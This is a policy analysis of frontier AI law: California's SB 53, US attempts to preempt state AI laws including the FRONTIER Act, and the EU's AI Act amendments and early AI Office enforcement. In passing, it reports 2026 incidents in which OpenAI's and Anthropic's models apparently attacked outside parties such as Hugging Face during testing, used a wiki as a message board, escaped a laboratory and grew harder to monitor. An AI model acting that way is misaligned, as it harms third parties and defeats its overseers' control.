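California's advantage is its concentration of developers. Wharton, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2025, reports that 32 of the world's top 50 AI firms are in California, though most firms on such a list don't train frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says California and the federal government have more capacity to bind frontier developers than any other jurisdiction.

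A government that controls only access to its market can mainly threaten to make selling there illegal or expensive, and a company can respond by leaving or by making a separate version for that market. A state where the company has its offices and staff can also regulate what the company does before it sells anything, including internal use. It can demand documents, question employees and protect those who report violations, and its courts can more easily enforce an order against a company with property in the state. To escape these powers, a company would have to move its staff, which is much harder than blocking Californian users. Josephson thought OpenAI would probably leave San Francisco if moving cost less than complying. SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, is far from making moving the cheaper option.

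A home state also has more to lose from regulating its own industry. Josephson compared AI regulation in California to Iowa regulating corn technology or West Virginia limiting coal. European regulators can fine American companies without worrying much about jobs and taxes in San Francisco, but California's governor cannot. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before signing the milder SB 53. California may therefore be reluctant to regulate the developers strictly, even though it is the government best able to do so.

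### How much time gradual spread needs

Legislators have moved faster on frontier AI than they did on privacy in Europe.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 |
| CCPA | June 2018 | June 2018 | January 2020 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |

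The GDPR took more than six years from proposal to application, and SB 53 took about one. Other states also copied California sooner on AI than on privacy. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act three months after SB 53 became law, whereas Virginia, the next state with a general privacy law, passed its law almost three years after California passed the CCPA.

Enforcement may not speed up as much. California's settlement with Sephora came nearly 32 months after the CCPA took effect. The same interval for SB 53 would end in late August 2028.

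By some forecasts, that is too late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. The update put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Other researchers expect it to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

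If the AI Futures Project is right, the slower ways for rules to spread will hardly have started. Compliance staff won't have had time to change jobs and take their habits with them, and courts won't have settled what a safety framework has to contain. Legislators will have little chance to correct mistakes the way Californians did when they passed the CPRA two years after the CCPA. Developers would also use AI systems as researchers inside their own companies first, where control over market access gives a government the least influence. The laws that matter would be those already in force where developers work, and they would have to be roughly right the first time.

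Erdil's median leaves about fourteen years. General privacy laws spread from one state to 23 in eight years, so there would be time for other governments to copy SB 53, regulators to bring cases and legislatures to close gaps such as the one that exempted the Hugging Face attack from reporting. But a law that has to work until 2040 will need updating. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a dangerous model may eventually need fewer operations than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. Josephson suggested that a panel of experts review any such threshold every other year, because otherwise a law could spread widely but gradually stop covering the models it was written for.

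## The US record: attempts to override state AI laws

A state law that has to work until 2040 can do so only if Congress does not override it. Since the spring of 2025, congressional Republicans, President Trump, a bipartisan pair of House members, three senators and Anthropic have proposed ways to override state AI laws. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had overridden a state law, although Colorado weakened its own law while the federal government was challenging it in court.

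### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Everything in such a bill has to concern the budget, so Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

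The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

House Republican leaders tried again that November. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes reports that they wanted to use the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", in a post quoted by Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter of objection from members of Congress to the leaders of both chambers. The leaders then left the provision out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

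### What a president can do without Congress

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order can't repeal or suspend a state law, but a president can use one to direct federal agencies to exercise their existing powers against the states.

The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can sue, but it needs a legal ground, and a judge decides the case. Ordinary preemption is a weak ground because Congress has passed no general AI statute for a state law to conflict with.

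The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of BEAD, a $42 billion federal broadband programme. They would lose "non-deployment" funds, roughly the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Losing the money might persuade a legislature to repeal its AI law, but the law stays in force unless the legislature repeals it. States could also challenge the condition in court, since Congress controls federal spending and an agency can add conditions only where Congress has allowed it to.

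The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the onerous state AI laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's alert *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Commerce had still not published a list after the Justice Department's first court action in late April.

The third attempt is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose two commissioners voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed each of these moves, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts don't have to agree. The FTC's theory also concerns the accuracy of AI outputs, so even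 if a court accepted it, it would hardly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require safety documents and incident reports.

### The suits over Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for instance in hiring. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before its 30 June start date, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The federal government joined the case on 24 April. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this seems to have been its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

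The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. It said the law made companies correct for unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block points out that the complaint did not mention the law's effects on interstate commerce, although the order lists those effects as a ground for suing.

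No court ruled on either claim. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mostly on giving people notice, which in EPIC's view drops many important safety and testing requirements. The federal government can fairly count this as a success, but it is hard to know how large a one, because Colorado's legislators were already trying to amend and delay the original law before the suit. xAI sued partly because those efforts looked likely to fail.

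The equal protection argument doesn't apply to the frontier laws, which don't concern race or sex. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling against any state.

### Pigs, pork and the Commerce Clause

A broader constitutional doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, could in principle be used against SB 53. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has not acted. The doctrine forbids states from favouring their own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

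The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the law mostly changed farming in other states, such as Iowa. The producers said that tracing each cut of meat back to its farm was impractical, and that they would have to raise pigs to California's standard for customers everywhere.

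This argument treats the cost-based California effect as a constitutional injury. The Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' case. All nine justices rejected a rule that would strike down a state law merely because it has large practical effects in other states, but they disagreed about the producers' claim under *Pike*. Four would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was excessive. Of the five who voted against them, three thought judges have no way to weigh money against animal welfare, and two thought the producers had not described a substantial enough burden.

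*Ross* makes a challenge to SB 53 difficult. The law treats Californian developers no better than others, and most of the companies it burdens are Californian. A judge would have to find that the burden, which is largely paperwork, clearly outweighs the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. That benefit is at least as hard to measure in money as the pig welfare at issue in *Ross*. A state law that dictated how developers train their models would be more vulnerable. Developers can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the law would bind the whole country at great cost, and most of the justices in *Ross* left some room for that kind of complaint.

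### Bills that offer something in return

The administration's own tools for overriding state AI laws are weak, so it needs Congress to act. The proposals before Congress have changed a good deal since 2025. The moratorium, as LawAI points out, would have put nothing in place of the state laws, but most of the later proposals would replace them with federal duties.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties instead | Position in early December 2026 |
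|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | A block on state laws | None agreed | Republican leaders left it out |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No state rules on AI development | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Still only a recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | No state rules on AI development for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | Its frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act |
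| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties in three areas | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | A sponsor is rewriting the override as a floor |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | An override of unknown scope | A duty of care and a power to block models | No text when the talks became public |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | An override of some state laws | Outside evaluation, and blocking through a court | Anthropic has promised to rewrite the override |

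Blackburn also released a draft in March that would override at least some state laws with a national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. She had helped defeat the moratorium the year before, so she evidently did not object then to preemption as such.

The draft Great American AI Act came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) dates it to 4 June. In an FAQ, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described the bill as a way to "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier law, SB 315. The bill would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was getting $15 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists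 whistleblower protection among the bill's requirements.

Industry, labour and civil society groups all had objections to the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have overridden California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI had sued over in December 2025. Critics complained that it would have replaced minimum requirements set by states with a federal limit on how strict requirements could be.

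The Senate talks involved Cruz, the majority leader John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that cites two aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the discussions. Under the proposal, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could stop the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court. The senators had not decided who would run the safety tests.

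On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

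### What the FRONTIER Act would take and give

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their narrower bill on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and much of the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

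In several respects the federal duties are stronger than the state duties they would replace:

- A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 leaves most of the content to the developer.
- Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate.
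- The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could cost about $30 million. In California it would cost at most $1 million.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, whereas under the Act loss of control is enough. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under the Act.

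Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, but the meaning of "new" is unclear. The sponsors plainly want to cover SB 53, but a court could decide that obligations older than the federal act are not new.

The override in section 9 also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers that pass 10²⁶ operations. The federal government would not require a company just below that threshold to report incidents, and states could not require it either. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, neither set of rules would cover some of those models until Congress acted.

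California's framework duty could also lapse a year before its replacement began. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, but section 9 has no delayed start and, unlike the June draft, no expiry date.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the changes since June but objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since none of the three areas clearly covers employees who speak up. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far in a statement reposted by Capitol Releases.

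On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, leaving stricter state laws in force. This would override very little, because a developer that meets a stricter federal rule will usually also meet the weaker state one. New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline if the federal deadline were longer. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, as a federal regulator does for state financial privacy laws under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Trahan has not released the full text.

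### After the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts them at 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with a few races undecided. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the new Congress meets in January unless the old one passes it first.

Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that Republicans will be unable to pass preemption for at least two years and that state rules will probably multiply. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a federal law within a few months that is stricter than the FRONTIER Act and overrides less state law. Most state laws would survive under either forecast.

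Hashim's forecast depends on more conditions. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to end debate. They would also need Trump's signature, and Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that he threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto". To override a veto, they would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if everyone voted. But Giella describes AI as one of the few subjects on which the parties might agree, and Hashim thinks the election defeat could make Trump more willing to sign.

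Floor preemption may make those votes harder to get. Companies and Republicans have accepted the idea of federal duties partly to get one set of rules, and a floor would impose those duties without making the rules uniform. A compromise might set a ceiling for a few things, such as the format of safety reports and the definition of an incident, and leave the rest to the states.

### The arguments on each side

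The most common argument for preemption is that state AI laws are costly and conflict with one another. CCIA, a technology trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that Broadband Breakfast notes rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it does not measure the cost of the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of companies and are nearly the same in California and New York.

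A better argument for preemption is democratic accountability. If training can't be divided by state, a strict California law determines what kind of model people in Ohio can use, even though they can't vote in California. Everyone affected has a representative in Congress.

National security is also a reason to regulate frontier AI federally. The federal government holds the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model would really help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, and it can protect sensitive reports better than several state offices can. It can also negotiate with other governments. Supporters of overriding state laws add that American developers are racing Chinese companies that don't have to follow fifty sets of state laws. This would be a serious objection to a state law that delayed training for months, but it is a weak one to SB 53, because complying takes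 a leading developer very little time.

Opponents reply that Congress has so far offered a trade in which the states would certainly give up enforcing their AI laws but might get no federal law in return. If the moratorium had passed in July 2025, California could not have enforced the frontier safety law it adopted that September, and no federal law would have replaced it.

Opponents of the FRONTIER Act also argue that states can try out rules before the whole country adopts them, and the Act itself supports this argument. Its definitions came largely from SB 53, and its wider definition of an incident avoids the flaw in SB 53's definition that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Supporters of preemption can accept this and still say that the testing is done. But few people would have predicted in 2025 which clause of SB 53 would fail first, and there is little reason to think the federal version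 has no such clause.

The arguments for preemption are much stronger when a federal law does more than the state laws it displaces. They hardly support a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them, because preventing a catastrophe is a national problem and therefore a reason to have a national rule.

### When Congress has overridden states before

Congress has dealt with state rules on new technology in very different ways.

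Congress acted early on nuclear power, which grew out of a secret federal weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept radiation safety under federal control. States could still regulate the economics of electricity, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new reactors on economic grounds.

California was the first to regulate car emissions. Carmakers feared a different standard in every state, and in 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own but let California apply for permission to set stricter limits. In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's limits. Manufacturers therefore faced at most two standards, and California could keep experimenting with new rules.

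The states fared worse on food labeling. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically engineered food took effect on 1 July 2016, and a federal law overrode it by the end of the month. Federal labels became compulsory only in 2022, so no state or federal label was mandatory for more than five years. The FRONTIER Act's timetable has a similar but shorter gap.

Congress has also passed something close to a pure moratorium. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Congress might likewise have extended the three-year limit in the June AI draft.

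The main failed attempt to override state laws concerned self-driving cars. In 2017 the House passed, without a recorded vote, a bill that would have overridden state rules on vehicle design. The Senate never passed its own version, and states continued to write their own rules.

These well-known cases are not a representative sample. But with car emissions, food labels and spam email, a strict state law threatened companies that sold nationally, and both parties could accept some federal replacement. The frontier AI laws impose much smaller costs, so companies are under less pressure to accept whatever Congress will give them. If AI becomes mainly a security matter, nuclear power may be the closer parallel, and Congress could act because of a frightening incident, regardless of what the state laws cost.

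### Compared with the pressure on privacy laws

No president campaigned against state privacy laws in this way. The main federal privacy bills came from committee leaders, and no administration set up a task force to sue California over the CCPA. Trump's involvement puts more pressure on state AI laws, especially in states that need federal money or where lawmakers already doubt their own statutes, as Colorado's did. It has also made preemption more partisan. From January, his veto could also protect state laws by blocking a federal bill that would override them.

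Companies were more united on privacy than AI developers are on AI regulation. Business groups disagreed about the details of a privacy law but wanted a single national one, and they had a mild state law to offer Congress as a model. Among AI developers, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, while Anthropic wrote its own federal bill. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them. An industry-funded political committee, Leading the Future, set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. By Hashim's account, the committee lost the only competitive race it entered in the midterms, while committees favouring AI safety did well.

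The largest difference between privacy and AI is in what supporters of preemption offer in exchange for it. On privacy they now offer less than they did, since the 2022 bill gave individuals some right to sue and the SECURE Data Act of 2026 gives them none. On AI they have gone within about a year from offering nothing to offering outside audits, daily fines and a power to halt a model. The state privacy laws survived largely because Democrats had little reason to accept what was offered. Democrats have more reason to accept a bill like the FRONTIER Act, so the frontier laws are probably more likely than the CCPA to give way to a federal statute, and less likely to disappear without one. If such a statute replaced them, many of SB 53's rules would continue as federal law, but California could no longer change them unless the statute set only a minimum standard.

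## The European record: whether the EU keeps and enforces its rules

Congress can override SB 53 but not the GDPR or the EU AI Act. Only the EU can weaken those laws, either by amending them or by not enforcing them. An amendment requires a proposal from the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. By early December 2026, the EU had amended the AI Act once and had not yet penalised anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

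### What the Commission wants to change in the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. White & Case's *EU Digital Omnibus* describes its aims as removing overlaps, cutting compliance costs and making the law clearer. One bill dealt with the AI Act, and another with the GDPR and other data laws. The second would change the GDPR in several ways:

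- Data would not count as personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. An advertising firm that stores browsing histories under random codes might then argue that the GDPR does not cover them.
- Companies could rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of consent, to train AI on personal data. People could still object.
- Companies would have to report a data breach to regulators only if it posed a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.
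- Companies could refuse a request for a copy of someone's data if the person was abusing the right for some purpose other than protecting that data.
- Websites would have to obey privacy choices that people set in their browsers, much as California requires with the Global Privacy Control. News publishers would be exempt.

The last of these would strengthen the law for most users, but the first could weaken it a great deal, because the GDPR's duties apply only to personal data. The Commission presented the new definition as a clarification based on recent court rulings. Europe's data protection authorities thought it went well beyond those rulings, and in February 2026 they urged Parliament and the Council to reject it.

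AI developers would benefit most from the amendment on training, but mainly because it would remove legal doubt. European regulators had already accepted in 2024 that a legitimate interest can sometimes justify training on personal data, and Meta has used that ground to train on Europeans' public posts since 2025.

None of these GDPR changes had become law by early December 2026. If they pass, Conventus Law expects a possible "ripple effect" abroad, since many countries and companies follow GDPR-style standards. Foreign statutes would stay the same, but companies that follow the GDPR worldwide to save money could lower their standards worldwide, so the EU's decision could reduce Americans' protections.

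### A delay for hiring software but not for frontier models

The AI bill moved much faster. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the two bodies approved it on 16 and 29 June (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, 2026), six days before the AI Act's main rules for high-risk uses would have begun.

| Rule | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted |
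|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | Up to 16 months later, depending on technical standards | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Up to 12 months later, depending on technical standards | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
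| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

The Commission said the delay was needed because companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late. It therefore proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards and other support were available, or by a final deadline at the latest, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). The deal described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* instead sets fixed dates, which are more predictable for companies but rule out an earlier start.

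Frontier developers mostly fall under a different part of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that delaying the high-risk rules does not directly affect the Commission's powers over those models. The amendment also extended those powers to some AI systems built on the models. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office now enforces rules for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so it can oversee ChatGPT as well as the model behind it.

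Developers may still feel an indirect effect. Until December 2027, a firm that builds hiring software on someone else's model has less reason to demand contract terms from the developer that reflect European rules. Such contracts were one of the likelier ways for European AI rules to spread.

### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, including for false or incomplete answers. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

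The European Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. This could be a sensible way to regulate a few companies whose technology changes every few months, but the discussions are confidential, so leniency is hard for outsiders to detect.

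The AI Office quickly took its first formal step, sending requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the office. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

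The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the office's first hard case. The wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board belongs to a group in Graz, Austria, so the episode directly affected the EU. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but Regnier would not disclose when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". Still, the Commission received a report under the Act, whereas California's emergency office found that the related attack on Hugging Face did not meet its threshold for one.

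OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

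On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission might lose such a case. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. Its position would presumably be stronger for any model already on sale in Europe at the time of the test. A ruling that the exemption covers escapes from a laboratory would leave the EU with little control over internal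 use.

The Commission was also still settling its procedures for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October under which several kinds of investigative step would restart a five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years. That would protect the Commission from running out of time but also permit very slow cases.

Published staffing figures differ because they count different things. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives 71 for the two units that enforce the rules, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

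Hiring has been slow, however. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in early 2026 the safety unit still had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as adviser. Pour Demain, a think tank that wants stricter enforcement, recommends having at least 160 staff working on general-purpose models alone by 2030.

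### Tariffs, visas and what the EU refused

Since early 2025, the Trump administration has pressed the EU to relax its technology rules. In a speech on AI in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance complained about the cost of complying with the GDPR. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

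The two sides reached a trade deal that summer. In their joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. It also confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make services such as Netflix pay telephone companies for the traffic they generate. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement did not commit the EU to change the GDPR, the AI Act or its laws on online platforms, and the Commission insisted that those laws were not up for negotiation.

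The United States kept asking the EU to change its digital rules. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU did so. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. In December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US trade office then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law.

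The Commission continued to pursue X, opening another investigation of the company in January 2026 over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But trade had affected at least one earlier enforcement decision. In September 2025 the press reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had delayed a competition fine on Google because of the tariff talks. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

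### Whose idea the softening was

Chambers, a legal publisher, describes lost investment and trade relations with the United States as a major reason for the EU's review of its technology rules. Europe would probably have softened them anyway. In a report for the Commission in September 2024, before Trump's election, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi blamed regulation for part of Europe's weak growth. According to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025), the Omnibus is part of a campaign to cut administrative burdens by 25%, which also covers environmental and defence rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

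The Commission refused to delay the rules that month. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that Virkkunen still opposed a delay in September. About two months later, in November, the Commission proposed one. It had already withdrawn a bill that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. By the time of the Omnibus, Virkkunen spoke of "regulatory clutter", according to IAPP.

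The rules the EU chose to soften give some indication of who influenced it. Delaying the high-risk rules helps employers, banks and makers of medical devices, many of them European. American frontier developers had more to gain from weaker duties for general-purpose models, and the US government had specifically objected to the code for those duties, but the EU kept them. So European pressure probably explains the changes to the AI Act better than American pressure does. The GDPR proposals are harder to interpret, because making AI training easier would help Google and Meta at least as much as any European company.

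One can also reasonably argue that the core of the AI Act has survived. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, finds that they rolled back nothing already in force. Legislators gave companies less extra time to mark AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed, and added the ban on sexual images, which the Commission had not proposed. The incidents of 2026 then made leniency harder to defend. In November a group of civil society organisations, members of Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to use every enforcement power in the Act, including fines and removal from the market.

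This case is weakest for the high-risk rules, which have never applied to anyone. The EU can postpone them again in 2027 and still truthfully say it has not rolled back any rule in force. The general-purpose rules are safer, since the companies they cover have already adapted and most of the large ones have signed the code.

### Eight years of the GDPR, four months of the AI Act

Enforcing the GDPR has also been difficult, partly because of how it divides the work among national regulators. A company with offices in several EU countries answers primarily to the regulator in the country of its main establishment, which for many American technology firms is Ireland. Regulators in other countries can object to a draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board settles any dispute.

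Two complaints filed in the GDPR's first days show how much the speed of enforcement can depend on which country's regulator handles a case. In May 2018 noyb, the organisation founded by Max Schrems, accused Google and Facebook of forcing users to consent to data processing. France's regulator could handle the Google complaint alone because it found that Google's Irish office did not make the relevant decisions at the time. It fined Google €50 million within eight months. The Facebook complaint, and a similar one about Instagram, went to Ireland's regulator, which at first accepted the company's main legal argument. Other regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland. Ireland fined the company a total of €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

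The EU kept the law and responded to such delays by adding deadlines. A regulation adopted in late 2025 will normally limit cross-border investigations to between 12 and 15 months, with extensions for complex cases. It applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

For general-purpose models, the AI Act avoids this problem because the Commission is the only enforcer. Central enforcement can still be slow. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that speed, an AI Act investigation opened in December 2026 would end around December 2028.

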